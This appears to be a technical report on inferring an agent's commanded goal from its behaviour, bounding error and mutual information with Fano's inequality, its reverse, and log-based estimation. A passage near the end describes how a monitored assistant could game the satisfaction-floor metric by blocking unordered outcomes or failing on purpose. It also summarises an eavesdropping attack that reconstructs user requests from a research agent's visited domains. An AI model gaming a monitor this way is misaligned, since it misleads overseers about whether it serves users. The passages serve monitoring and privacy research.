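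Appendix G of Modirshanechi and colleagues extends their lemma to unequal priors with a stronger form of consistency:

p(S' = g | g) ≥ max{1, p(g′)/p(g)} · p(S' = g | g′).

Dividing the exact condition by p(g) gives the inequality in Appendix G, but with the ratio p(g′)/p(g) alone. When g′ is rarer than g, this ratio is below 1, so the exact condition allows the diagonal entry to be somewhat smaller than another entry in its column, while the one in Appendix G does not. The Appendix G condition is therefore stronger than it needs to be: it is sufficient for the identity decoder to be optimal, but not necessary.

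With two rooms the two conditions are equivalent, but with three, one can hold without the other. Suppose half of all orders are for A and a quarter each are for B and C. The robot reaches A, B and C with probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) under an order for A, (0.7, 0.3, 0) under an order for B, and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) under an order for C. It reaches A more often under an order for B than under an order for A, so it is inconsistent in both the ordinary and the stronger sense. But if we multiply each row of probabilities by the frequency of its order, the largest products in the three columns are 0.3, 0.075 and 0.175, all on the diagonal. The identity decoder is therefore optimal, succeeding 55% of the time.

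Choosing skills well cannot guarantee either condition when priors are unequal, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say the same of their condition. In the two-room example, the exact condition for room B would require the robot to reach B with a probability of at least 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 when ordered there, which is impossible because a probability cannot be more than 1. The robot already reaches B every time it is ordered there, so it could meet the condition only by straying into B on at most one in nine of its trips to A. If the floor is so slippery that no policy can reach A more than 70% of the time, even an optimal robot fails the condition.

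The relabelling result also depends on equal priors. If the two-room robot swaps its responses to A and B, the identity decoder's accuracy drops to 3%, but the Bayes-optimal decoder's accuracy rises from 90% to 97%. It rises because the robot now always goes to B when sent to A, the common order, and its response varies only when it is sent to B.

### What each decoder has to know

An observer using the identity decoder needs to know only which goal each state satisfies. Relabelling in Hindsight Experience Replay assumes the same knowledge, which *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes as a function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves.

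*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) examines when this kind of relabelling correctly infers the agent's task. It treats relabelling as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour. Relabelling with the final state is exactly right if the reward for ending anywhere other than the goal is minus infinity. An agent with that reward never misses, so its final state identifies the goal with certainty. The paper adds that this reward is rarely the measure of success people care about. The three-room robot often misses, and its final state is still the best guess at its goal, but an observer who treated that guess as certain would be badly overconfident when the robot is in C.

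The same paper shows why the rule is hard to extend to tasks other than reaching a state. The natural extension, guessing the task on which the agent scored highest, can fail when tasks offer different amounts of reward. In the paper's example, one of two tasks offers larger rewards, so this rule assigns both of the agent's trajectories to that task. Subtracting a term that reflects how much reward each task makes available assigns each trajectory to the right one, but the observer then needs to know how hard every task is, which the identity decoder does not need.

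The Bayes-optimal decoder needs the prior and enough of the confusion table to find the largest weighted entry in each column. Without records of past behaviour, an observer must predict how the agent would act under every candidate goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) calls it implausible that people infer goals this way. An observer that assumes agents act optimally must work out the optimal plan for every goal in advance. The paper instead models agents that plan a few steps ahead and then replan, so the observer can build up partial plans as the agent acts.

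An observer with a wrong table can do worse than one with none. If the observer believes the three-room robot is rewired when it is the original, they will guess A for C, B for A and C for B. These guesses are right only (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 30% of the time, less than half as often as the identity decoder's.

The observer also needs to know which order produces which behaviour. An observer who learned the three rows from watching many trips, without knowing the orders, could match rows to orders in six ways, all of which fit the observations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann studied a more general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns rewards into behaviour. Even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, any reward function fits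 it when paired with some planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives a simple example, in which someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative.

The observer of the robot is better off, because the list of goals is short and an assumption of consistency can determine how to match the rows to the goals. Only one of the six possible matchings puts the largest entry of every column on the diagonal. But this assumes something about the robot's competence that the unlabelled trips can't confirm. Records of trips with known orders could confirm it, and they would also reveal whether the robot had been rewired.

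## Bounding error and information with Fano's inequality and its reverse

An observer without the full confusion table may still know either how often the agent reaches its commanded goal or how many bits of information the reached state carries about that goal. The observer can then use Fano's inequality and its reverse to bound the other quantity.

### The proof

After guessing Ĝ, the observer faces two questions: was the guess right, and if not, which goal was it? Let E be 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let p_e be the probability of a wrong guess. Anyone who knows both the guess and the goal also knows E, so including E adds no uncertainty:

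H(G | Ĝ) = H(E, G | Ĝ) = H(E | Ĝ) + H(G | E, Ĝ).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about whether the guess was right. It is at most the binary entropy of the error rate,

h(p_e) = p_e log₂ (1/p_e) + (1 − p_e) log₂ (1/(1 − p_e)).

The second term is the uncertainty about the goal for someone who knows whether the guess was right. A right guess leaves none. A wrong one leaves N − 1 candidates, which is at most log₂(N − 1) bits. Because the observer computes the guess from the reached state, the data-processing inequality gives H(G | S') ≤ H(G | Ĝ), and therefore

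H(G | S') ≤ h(p_e) + p_e log₂(N − 1).

This is Fano's inequality, which *The Interplay between Error, Total Variation, Alpha-Entropy and Guessing* (Rioul, 2023) dates to 1952. It holds for every decoder, including bad ones and ones that guess partly at random.

### From success to information

With N equally likely goals, the observer starts with log₂ N bits of uncertainty. Writing x = 1 − p_e for the decoder's success probability gives

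I(G; S') ≥ log₂ N − h(x) − (1 − x) log₂(N − 1).

This is the lower bound in Theorem 6.1 of Modirshanechi and colleagues, who apply it to the identity decoder, so x is also the agent's success rate. An agent that reaches 95% of its goals from a list of 1,024 must therefore reveal at least 9.21 of the 10 bits, whatever it does in the other 5% of episodes. For the uneven three-room table, where x is 63.3%, the bound is 1.585 − 0.948 − 0.367 = 0.270 bits.

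An identity in Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, makes the formula easier to read. The right-hand side equals

d(x ‖ 1/N) = x log₂ (x / (1/N)) + (1 − x) log₂ ((1 − x) / (1 − 1/N)),

the binary relative entropy, which measures how far the success rate x is from the chance rate 1/N. It is zero when the decoder does no better than blind guessing, and it grows as the success rate moves away from chance in either direction.

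### From information to error

The inequality also limits how reliable any observer can be. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely goals and the reached state carries 5 bits of information about which one was commanded. Then 5 bits of uncertainty remain, so the error rate p_e must satisfy h(p_e) + p_e log₂ 1,023 ≥ 5, which means it is at least 40.3%. This limit holds however much computing power the observer has, because the proof doesn't depend on how the observer arrives at the guess.

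Many papers use a simpler form, which replaces h(p_e) with its maximum of 1 bit and log₂(N − 1) with log₂ N:

p_e ≥ 1 − (I(G; S') + 1) / log₂ N.

Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain Fano's inequality as requiring the information to be close to the initial uncertainty before errors can become rare. For 1,024 goals and 5 bits of information, the bound is 1 − 6/10 = 40%, and the extra 1 bit in the numerator weakens it very little because the initial uncertainty is 10 bits. With two goals, the initial uncertainty is only 1 bit, so the bound becomes p_e ≥ −I(G; S'), which is true of any error rate.

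The full inequality still works for two goals, where it becomes h(p_e) ≥ 1 − I(G; S'). For the two-room robot that goes to the wrong room 10% of the time, the information is 0.531 bits and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 10%, which equals the actual rate. For the uneven three-room table, the simple form gives a lower bound of 6.5% and the full form gives 26.7%, while the best decoder's error is 36.7%.

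### The reverse bound

Fano's inequality shows that an observer must make errors when the states carry little information about the goal. The reverse Fano bound gives an upper limit on the error rate of an observer who uses the Bayes-optimal decoder, and this limit falls as the information increases.

When a single reached state leaves the observer's best guess with a probability of 1/k, the remaining uncertainty is lowest if k goals are equally likely and the observer can rule out all the others. The error rate is then 1 − 1/k and the remaining uncertainty is log₂ k bits. The first four corner points are therefore no error with 0 bits, 50% error with 1 bit, 66.7% with 1.585 bits, and 75% with 2 bits.

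For error rates between these corners, the observer does best with a mixture of states. Take a success rate of 75% with two goals. If every state leaves odds of 75 to 25, the remaining uncertainty is 0.811 bits. If instead half the episodes reveal the goal completely and the other half leave a coin flip, the success rate is still 75% but the average uncertainty is only 0.5 bits. Mixtures like this lie on the straight lines between neighbouring corners, so the bound is piecewise linear. With k = ⌊1/x⌋, the largest whole number not above 1/x, it is

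H(G | S') ≥ ((k+1)x − 1) · k log₂ k + (1 − kx) · (k+1) log₂(k+1).

Here ((k+1)x − 1)k is the share of episodes that leave k equally likely goals, and (1 − kx)(k+1) is the share that leave k + 1. Subtracting the right-hand side from log₂ N gives the upper bound on information in Theorem 6.1. When the success rate is at least one half, k is 1 except at exactly one half, and the upper bound simplifies to

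I(G; S') ≤ log₂ N − 2(1 − x).

For the uneven three-room table, this upper bound is 1.585 − 0.733 = 0.852 bits. A success rate of 63.3% therefore means the mutual information is between 0.270 and 0.852 bits, and its true value is 0.482 bits.

Modirshanechi and colleagues take the reverse bound from Rioul and from a 1968 note by Tebbe and Dwyer. Rioul credits it to Kovalevsky, who derived it in 1965. According to *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory*, Kovalevsky, Chu and Chueh, and Tebbe and Dwyer found it independently. The paper also cites a related study by Feder and Merhav.

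Rioul's proof uses what he calls Robin Hood operations, which move probability from a more likely goal to a less likely one without overshooting and never lower the entropy. If the top probability is fixed, reversing these operations concentrates the rest as far as possible, which gives the least uncertain distribution. Applying them among the wrong goals spreads the remaining probability evenly, which gives the most uncertain distribution and therefore Fano's bound. Sason and Verdú extend both results to Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon's, and obtain generally tighter limits on the error than Shannon's entropy gives.

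Sason and Verdú's survey gives two simpler upper bounds on the Bayes-optimal error rate that are useful for quick estimates. One is half the remaining uncertainty H(G | S') in bits, which equals the reverse bound when that uncertainty is at most 1 bit. The other is 1 − 2^(−H(G | S')), which meets the reverse bound at every corner.

The two inequalities together can leave a wide range of possible success rates. With 1,024 goals and 5 bits of information, the best observer's success rate can be anywhere from 3.1% to 59.7%, and an agent exists for each extreme. For the low end, suppose a building has 32 corridors with 32 rooms each, and the robot always takes the right corridor but then enters a random room there. The corridor gives the observer 5 bits, but the observer still has to guess among its 32 rooms. At the high end, the robot reaches its commanded room 59.7% of the time and otherwise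 ends up in any of the other 1,023 with equal probability. An observer who needs only the right corridor would do better with the first robot, even though both robots give 5 bits.

### Why the reverse bound needs the best decoder

Fano's inequality applies to any decoder's error rate, but the reverse bound applies only to the Bayes-optimal error rate, because a bad decoder can be wrong however much information is available. For example, if a robot always goes to the wrong one of two rooms, the room it reaches determines the commanded goal, but the identity decoder, which guesses the room reached, is always wrong.

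The reverse bound can fail if the observer uses the success rate of a decoder that isn't Bayes-optimal, as the relabelled three-room table shows. Relabelling leaves the information at 0.482 bits but cuts the identity decoder's success rate to 1/15, or 6.7%. With that rate, the reverse bound gives a remaining uncertainty of at least log₂ 15 = 3.907 bits, although the uncertainty about three goals can't exceed 1.585 bits. The resulting upper bound on the information is −2.322 bits, which is impossible. The Bayes-optimal decoder still succeeds 63.3% of the time, and its rate gives the correct bound of 0.852 bits.

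This is why Modirshanechi and colleagues require a consistent policy for the upper bound but not for the lower one. When goals are equally likely, consistency makes the identity decoder Bayes-optimal, so the bound can use the agent's success rate. The reverse bound then also limits the agent's own error rate. If a consistent agent reveals 9.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,024 goals, half a bit of uncertainty remains. The error rate is therefore at most 25%, and the agent reaches its goal at least 75% of the time. Without consistency, the reverse bound limits only the error of an observer who knows how to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour.

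Fano's inequality remains valid for the relabelled table, and the identity decoder's 6.7% success rate gives a lower bound of 0.298 bits. This is higher than the 0.270 bits from the best decoder's 63.3%, because 6.7% is further from chance in relative entropy. A decoder that is wrong this often is informative because the observer has good reason to rule out its guess.

The below-chance part of the bound needs an exact success rate, though. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from a measure of people's capabilities that can understate how often the decoder is right. Even when this figure is below chance, the true rate could equal chance, and the outcome could then carry no information. They therefore set their lower bound to zero whenever the figure is at or below chance.

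### When each bound is exact

Fano's bound is exact when the observer is equally likely to be wrong in every reached state and, after a wrong guess, all the other goals are equally likely. The first robot in this report reaches the commanded room 80% of the time and each wrong room 10% of the time. It meets both conditions, so Fano's formula gives its 0.663 bits exactly.

The uneven table breaks both conditions, and each violation accounts for part of its 0.212-bit gap. About 0.075 bits come from differences in the error rate, which is 43% when the robot is in A, 12.5% in B and 47% in C. The other 0.137 bits arise because the remaining orders are not equally likely when a guess is wrong. For instance, if the robot is in B and the order was not for B, the order must have been for C.

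The reverse bound is exact when the goals that remain possible after each reached state are equally likely, and their number differs by at most one between states. Modirshanechi and colleagues' example of three goals and two reachable states meets this condition if the agent goes to g₁ when commanded to reach g₁ or the unreachable s, and to g₂ when commanded to reach g₂. An observer who finds the agent at g₂ is certain of the goal, while one who finds it at g₁ is left with two equally likely goals. The best decoder succeeds two thirds of the time, and the reverse bound gives 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits, which equals the information the state provides about the goal.

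| Agent with three equally likely goals | Best decoder's success | Fano's lower bound | True information | Reverse bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 80% | 0.663 | **0.663** | 1.185 |
| Uneven three-room table | 63.3% | 0.270 | **0.482** | 0.852 |
| Two reachable states | 66.7% | 0.333 | **0.918** | 0.918 |

The agent with two reachable states reveals more about its goal than the robot with even errors, although it reaches its goal less often. For a consistent agent, a higher success rate raises both bounds on the information, but the ranges overlap so much that the information itself may not increase.

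### Unequal priors

When some goals are more common than others, the observer starts with H(G) bits of uncertainty and not log₂ N. Modirshanechi and colleagues make this substitution in both bounds:

H(G) − h(x) − (1 − x) log₂(N − 1) ≤ I(G; S') ≤ H(G) − L(x),

where L(x) is the reverse bound on the remaining uncertainty and the x in the upper bound must again belong to the Bayes-optimal decoder. The agent's own success rate will do if the policy meets the stronger form of consistency for unequal priors.

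When the two-room robot receives 90% of its orders for A, the initial uncertainty about the goal is 0.469 bits, and the best decoder always guesses A and succeeds 90% of the time. The information must then lie between 0 and 0.269 bits, and its true value is 0.158 bits. The identity decoder succeeds only 73% of the time, and using its success rate instead would give an upper bound of −0.071 bits, which is impossible because information cannot be negative.

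Another approach compares the observer with someone who guesses blindly. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, wanted to know how well a robot can possibly do with a given sensor. They proved a generalised Fano inequality that limits the robot's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the sensor's information about the hidden state and the best reward possible without the sensor. An observer guessing a goal faces the same one-step problem, with the goal as the hidden state, the reached state as the sensor reading and a reward of 1 for a right guess. If b is the success rate of the best blind guess, the best decoder's success rate x satisfies

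d(x ‖ b) ≤ I(G; S').

With equally likely goals, b is 1/N and this reduces to Fano's inequality. With unequal priors, either version can give the stronger bound. For the two-room robot, b is 90%, so by this measure even perfect recovery would need only 0.152 bits. The state carries 0.158 bits, so this inequality sets no limit, while the version with H(G) shows that the error rate is at least 5.6%.

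The ranking reverses when a list contains many rare goals. Suppose four rooms each receive 24% of the orders, another 1,020 rooms share the remaining 4%, and the reached state carries 0.5 bits about the goal. The version with H(G) gives a minimum error of about 15%, because its log₂(N − 1) term allows for all 1,023 other rooms being equally likely after a wrong guess. The comparison with blind guessing gives about 37%. Both bounds are valid, so an observer can use the larger.

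### Goals on a continuous scale

Exact recovery is the wrong criterion when goals vary continuously. Suppose the dispatcher sends a robot to a random point along a 10-metre corridor, and the robot always stops at a random point in the same half as the target. Its position carries 1 bit about the target, but the observer has no chance of naming the target exactly. Dividing the corridor into cells does not solve the problem. The simple form of Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate of about 80% for 1-centimetre cells, 85% for 1-millimetre cells and 90% for 0.01-millimetre cells. This bound approaches 100% as the cells shrink, although the observer's typical error in metres does not change.

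A better question is how often the guess falls within some tolerance t of the target. In the traditional approach, which Scarlett and Cevher describe, the analyst picks a finite set of targets far enough apart that any sufficiently accurate guess identifies one of them, then applies Fano's inequality to that set. Adding targets makes identification harder, but if they are too close together, an accurate guess no longer identifies the right one. They write that choosing the set is often considered "somewhat of an art". The method also bounds performance on the worst targets, while an observer with a prior usually cares about the average.

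Duchi and Wainwright (2013), in *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation*, avoid the special set. Their proof splits the uncertainty as before, but the first question is now whether the guess was close enough. A close guess still leaves all the goals within the tolerance, so the number of goals gives way to the number of distinguishable regions. For a target drawn uniformly from a region of volume V,

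P(distance ≥ t) ≥ 1 − (I(G; S') + 1) / log₂ (V / V_t),

where V_t is the largest volume within distance t of any one point. With a tolerance of half a metre, the observer's guess covers at most 1 metre of the corridor, so V / V_t is 10. One bit of information then gives an error rate of at least 39.8%, and this figure does not depend on any grid.

The generalised inequality from Majumdar and colleagues applies to the same case if the observer earns a reward of 1 for any guess within the tolerance. A blind guess succeeds 10% of the time, and 1 bit of information can raise this to at most 57.7%, slightly below the 60.2% limit from Duchi and Wainwright's formula. The inequality also allows a non-uniform prior and a reward that declines gradually with distance. Both limits are well above the 20% success rate of this robot's observer, who knows only which half of the corridor contains the goal.

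Tolerances also affect the lower bound on information given by the agent's success rate, because one final position can satisfy several goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a bound for overlapping goals by comparing the agent's success rate with the chance that its outcome would satisfy a randomly drawn goal. Suppose a corridor has ten equally likely targets, the robot satisfies the commanded one 90% of the time, and each final position satisfies two targets on average. The chance rate is 20%, so the information is at least d(0.9 ‖ 0.2) = 1.65 bits. If each position satisfied only one target, the same success rate would guarantee at least 2.54 bits.

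## Estimating goal recovery from logged episodes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows either the confusion table or a success rate. An observer who starts with a log of past episodes has to estimate these numbers, and a run of good luck can make the agent's goals look easier to recover than they are. The log must include some calibration episodes, in which the dispatcher recorded both the order and the room the robot reached.

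### From a count of hits to a number of bits

The simplest method is to count how often the reached state equals the goal, lower that rate to allow for luck, and put the lowered rate into Fano's bound. Hoeffding's inequality supplies the allowance. With n independent episodes and an observed hit rate x̂, the true rate is at least

x̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the confusion table looks like.

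Suppose a robot with three equally likely goals reaches the commanded room in 127 of 200 episodes, or 63.5%. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, so the allowance is √(2.996/400) = 0.0865 and the lower limit is 54.8%. Fano's bound then gives

I(G; S') ≥ 1.585 − h(0.548) − 0.452 × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.585 − 0.993 − 0.452 = 0.14 bits.

By the data-processing inequality, the full trajectory also carries at least 0.14 bits. If the lower limit had been at or below the chance rate of one third, the guaranteed minimum would have been zero.

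The uneven three-room table, with its true success rate of 63.3%, could easily have produced this log, and its mutual information is 0.482 bits. The guarantee falls short of that partly because of sampling error, since using the raw rate of 63.5% in Fano's bound would have given 0.273 bits. The rest of the shortfall comes from the bound itself, which assumes the least informative pattern of misses. Ten times as many episodes with the same hit rate would raise the guarantee to 0.23 bits, but even more episodes could not raise it much past 0.27. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a similar gap without sampling error when they computed exact values for 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations with five goals. Fano's bound averaged 0.274 bits, compared with a true average of 0.497.

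A sharper confidence limit also helps. The exact binomial limit for 127 hits in 200 is about 57.5%, which guarantees 0.18 bits.

The calibration episodes have to resemble the ones the observer cares about, with the same policy, starting conditions and mix of orders. If 60% of the logged orders were for C and 20% each for A and B, the robot with the uneven table would average 70% hits. For a uniform prior, the observer should calculate the hit rate for each order and then average the three. With 200 episodes split this way, the allowance grows from 8.7 to 9.9 percentage points because the rates for A and B come from only 40 episodes each.

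### Why a fitted decoder needs fresh episodes

An observer who doubts that the agent is consistent may prefer to estimate the Bayes-optimal decoder. The natural way is to find the most common order among the logged episodes that ended in each room, and to guess that order whenever an episode ends there. Scoring this decoder on the same log is misleading, because it uses the order with the largest count for each room, even when that count was largest by luck. On those episodes, it can therefore never score below the identity decoder.

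If a robot ignores its orders and is equally likely to be in any of the three rooms at each step, no decoder can be right more than a third of the time on average. Yet a decoder fitted to the final rooms of 200 episodes will score about 39% on those same episodes. If the observer uses ten-step sequences of rooms instead, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and the chance that all 200 logged ones differ is about 71%. When they all differ, the fitted decoder memorizes the order that went with each sequence, so it scores 100% on the log and 33% on new episodes.

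The observer can avoid this problem by fitting the decoder on some episodes and scoring it on others. With 100 episodes for each purpose, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the second hundred, but the allowance grows to 12.2 percentage points. The resulting lower limit on the fitted decoder's success rate also holds for the Bayes-optimal decoder, which does at least as well as any fitted decoder. The observer can use this limit in Fano's bound, but not in the reverse bound, which requires the Bayes-optimal decoder's own success rate.

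Splitting the log by time step can undo the separation between fitting and scoring, because it puts moments from one episode in both sets and the decoder can then recognise the episode. Scoring twenty decoders on the held-out episodes and reporting the best can also undo it, because the best score may be partly luck, though dividing δ by twenty corrects for that. The identity decoder has nothing to fit, so the observer can score it on all 200 episodes. This is a good reason to prefer it when the agent is plausibly consistent and its goals are equally likely.

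### Estimating the information itself

Could the observer skip the decoder and estimate mutual information directly? The obvious estimate puts the observed frequencies into the formula, and for small logs it tends to come out too high. When the robot ignores its orders, the estimate averages roughly

(rows − 1)(columns − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

as long as the log has many episodes per cell. For a table with three rows and three columns and 200 episodes this is only 0.014 bits. For the ten-step sequences the approximation breaks down completely: if no sequence repeats, the estimate is about 1.585 bits, the maximum, for a robot that reveals nothing. No estimator escapes bias for every distribution, as *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) points out.

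A quick check is to shuffle the orders among the episodes and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes any connection between order and outcome, so a sound estimate should drop to about zero, but the estimate from the ten-step sequences would stay at 1.585 bits.

A learned decoder offers a safer route if it outputs probabilities and not just a guess. Write q(g | s') for the probability it gives to goal g after seeing state s'. Then

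I(G; S') ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(G | S')],

where E is the average over episodes. This is a variational lower bound, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace to Barber and Agakov's work of 2003. The derivation in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019) shows where the slack comes from. The two sides differ by the average relative entropy between the true posterior and the decoder's probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when the decoder is exactly right.

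For the uneven three-room table, the true posterior gives the full 0.482 bits. A cruder decoder that always puts 63.3% probability on the room reached and splits the rest evenly gives 0.270 bits, the same as Fano's bound. An overconfident decoder that puts 98% on the room reached and 1% on each of the others makes the same guesses but gives −0.87 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so this lower bound is true but useless. *ML-PWS* (2025), which estimates information between experimental time series, states more generally that the bound goes negative when the mismatch between model and reality exceeds the true information.

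The observer must also compute this average on held-out episodes and calculate a separate confidence limit for it. Hoeffding's inequality requires the logarithm to stay within a known range, so the decoder must never give any goal too small a probability. Suppose an observer has the true posterior for the uneven table and raises its single zero to 5%. With 200 held-out episodes, the guaranteed information would typically be about 0.11 bits, which is less than the hit count gives. With 2,000 episodes, it would be about 0.35 bits, compared with 0.23 from the hit count.

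### How much a finite log can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved a general limit on such guarantees in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. If a procedure takes n samples, with n at least 50, and returns a lower bound on the information that is valid with 99% probability for every possible distribution, then with probability at least 96% that bound will be no more than 2 ln n + 5 nats. For 200 episodes, the ceiling is about 15.6 nats, or 22.5 bits.

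Suppose 200 episodes show 200 different goals, each followed by its own distinctive state. The goals might come from an unlimited list or from a list of six million. As in the birthday paradox, the chance of a repeat depends on the number of pairs, but 200 random draws from six million goals still contain a repeat only about once in 300 tries. Both cases therefore produce the same kind of log, so a guarantee that covers both can't promise more information about the goal than the six-million-goal list allows, which is about 22.5 bits.

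For three rooms the ceiling is irrelevant, because the information can't exceed 1.585 bits anyway. It usually doesn't apply to an observer with a very long list of goals either, because that observer usually knows the prior, which the theorem doesn't assume. Suppose a dispatcher draws each target uniformly from a grid of 2⁴⁰ cells, about a trillion, and the robot reaches the exact cell in all 200 episodes. At 99% confidence the hit rate is at least 89%, and Fano's bound gives about 35 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the observer knows how the dispatcher chose the targets and can rule out the shorter list.

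Knowing H(G) also improves the alternative that McAllester and Stratos recommend. They write mutual information as a difference of two entropies and estimate each by fitting a model. In a synthetic test with 128 samples per training step and a true value of 106.3 nats, their estimate was 104.2, while a popular contrastive estimator got stuck at 4.85, the natural logarithm of 128. Because both entropies are uncertain, their method guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it returned −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs of news articles. When H(G) is known, only one entropy has to be estimated, and the difference becomes the variational lower bound described above.

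Later work has clarified when this problem occurs more than it has solved it. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) still finds that estimates level off when the true information is high. But *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* finds neural estimators reliable when a few underlying variables carry the dependence, the network is flexible enough to capture it, and there are enough data to resolve it. Its method also uses an early-stopping rule that prevents the estimate from growing without limit. The three conditions for reliability may well hold for a robot whose commands differ only in a target position, but an observer would have to check.

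### Goals that overlap

Comparing the hit rate with a chance rate of 1/N assumes that each outcome satisfies exactly one goal. When goals overlap, an agent can score hits by accident, as a robot does when it visits every room.

The satisfaction floor of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, their Theorem 6.1, corrects for this with two averages. One is P, the share of episodes that satisfy the commanded goal. The other is K, the average number of goals on the list that an episode satisfies, commanded or not. With N equally likely goals, K/N is the hit rate by chance, meaning the chance that an episode satisfies a goal drawn at random without regard to the order. The floor is

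I(G; trajectory) ≥ d(P ‖ K/N),

where d is the binary relative entropy from the discussion of Fano's bound.

Mutual information is the relative entropy between the distribution of goals and trajectories as they actually occur together and the distribution we get by pairing them at random. If we record only whether the trajectory in each pair satisfies the goal, the answer is yes with probability P for the actual pairs and K/N for the random ones. Discarding detail cannot increase relative entropy, so the relative entropy between the two yes-or-no distributions, d(P ‖ K/N), is at most the mutual information.

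If each episode satisfies exactly one goal, K is 1 and the floor is d(P ‖ 1/N), the relative-entropy form of Fano's bound for the identity decoder. If some episodes satisfy no goal, K falls below 1 and the floor can be higher. For the two-room robot that reaches the commanded room 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down in the corridor, P and K are both 0.9. Its floor is d(0.9 ‖ 0.45) = 0.654 bits. Fano's bound gives 0.531 bits, and the true value is 0.9 bits. For the touring robot, P and K/N are both 1, so the floor is zero.

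An observer can estimate both averages from a log if it records the commanded goals and the observer can check which goals each episode satisfied. In the earlier corridor with ten targets, the robot satisfies the commanded one 90% of the time, and each final position satisfies two on average. If these figures come from 200 episodes, the observer needs a lower limit on P and an upper limit on K/N. With a 2.5% risk of error for each, the limits are 80.4% and 29.6%, and the floor falls from 1.65 bits to 0.80. If the corridor's layout makes it impossible to satisfy more than two targets at once, K/N is at most 20% without any sampling, and the floor rises to 1.25 bits.

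Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the floor to monitor how much the outcomes a deployed system produces still reflect its users' goals. They warn against rewarding the system for a high reading, because that would corrupt the measurement. In the corridor example, cutting accidental hits from an average of 1.1 per episode to 0.1 would raise the floor from 1.65 to 2.54 bits without helping anyone reach a target, so an assistant could earn reward by blocking outcomes that nobody had ordered. It could also earn reward by failing on purpose. With three goals, an agent that always satisfies exactly one of the two wrong ones has a floor of 0.585 bits. Anyone monitoring the floor should therefore also check that P is above K/N.

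### Measured recovery in trained agents

Researchers who infer goals from behaviour seldom report numbers that fit these bounds, but Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) come close in *GRAIL*. Their method learns to imitate the agent separately for each candidate goal, then picks the goal whose imitation best predicts the observed actions. In one test, the agent was a simulated robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to reach four targets. For each target, they fitted the method on 150 trajectories and tested it on 50 others, using only 2% of each test trajectory. When they added noise to the arm's actions, the method's F₁-score, which combines precision and recall, was up to about 0.4 higher than that of a method that trains its own agents on the reward.

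Another test used a small grid world, with hand-made paths in place of a trained agent. With six goals and shortest paths, the best version of the method scored 0.58 after seeing 10% of a path and 0.92 after 30%. When the paths were equally short but followed a habitual route, it identified the correct goal out of two perfectly. A rival method that had learned its own optimal behaviour scored between 0.3 and 0.5, in effect because it used the wrong confusion table.

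Fano's bound uses the share of correct guesses, not an F₁-score. If a decoder got 180 of the robot-arm test's 200 held-out trajectories right, the observer could guarantee about 1.0 of the 2 bits of goal information. That figure would apply to the opening fragment of the trajectory, including its actions, not to the reached state.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list, with 24 destinations for simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians follow a programmed rule, so the experiment is more a test of decoders than of trained agents. Because the rule is known, the researchers can build a near-optimal decoder from it and compare learned decoders against that.

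For language-model agents, the most detailed measurements come from a privacy attack. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a user's request an eavesdropper can reconstruct from the web domains an agent visits, without seeing any page. On one set of requests, the agent GPT-Researcher visited about 70 domains per request. The attackers gave a language model five example requests with their domain traces, then tested it on 20 held-out requests. Another language model rated the reconstructions from 0 to 1, and they averaged 0.77 for matching the user's purpose and 0.52 for matching the specific subject. Two other agents, AutoGen and Browser-Use, left sparser traces, and reconstructions from them scored 0.57 and 0.54 for purpose.

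These are similarity ratings, and they have no chance rate for comparison because there is no list of candidate requests. Free-form goals also lack a single right answer. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) infers users' intentions from their clicks and screens. It cites earlier work in which people's descriptions of the intention agreed for only 80% of web sessions and 76% of phone sessions.

Other researchers look for the goal inside the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model moving through a grid world encodes the approximate location of its goal in its internal activity. An observer who can read this activity has different evidence from one who sees only where the agent ends up.

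No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied Fano's bound or the satisfaction floor to a trained agent's measured hit rate. *InfoPO* (2026) applies Fano's inequality to language-model agents, but its agent is the observer and the user holds the hidden goal. An experiment on the agent's own goals would need to draw commands at random from a fixed list and use a decoder that picks from the same list. It would also need more than 20 test episodes, because with 20 equally likely commands, even 20 correct guesses out of 20 would guarantee only about 2.3 of the goal's 4.3 bits under Hoeffding's limit.

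## Watching several episodes under the same command

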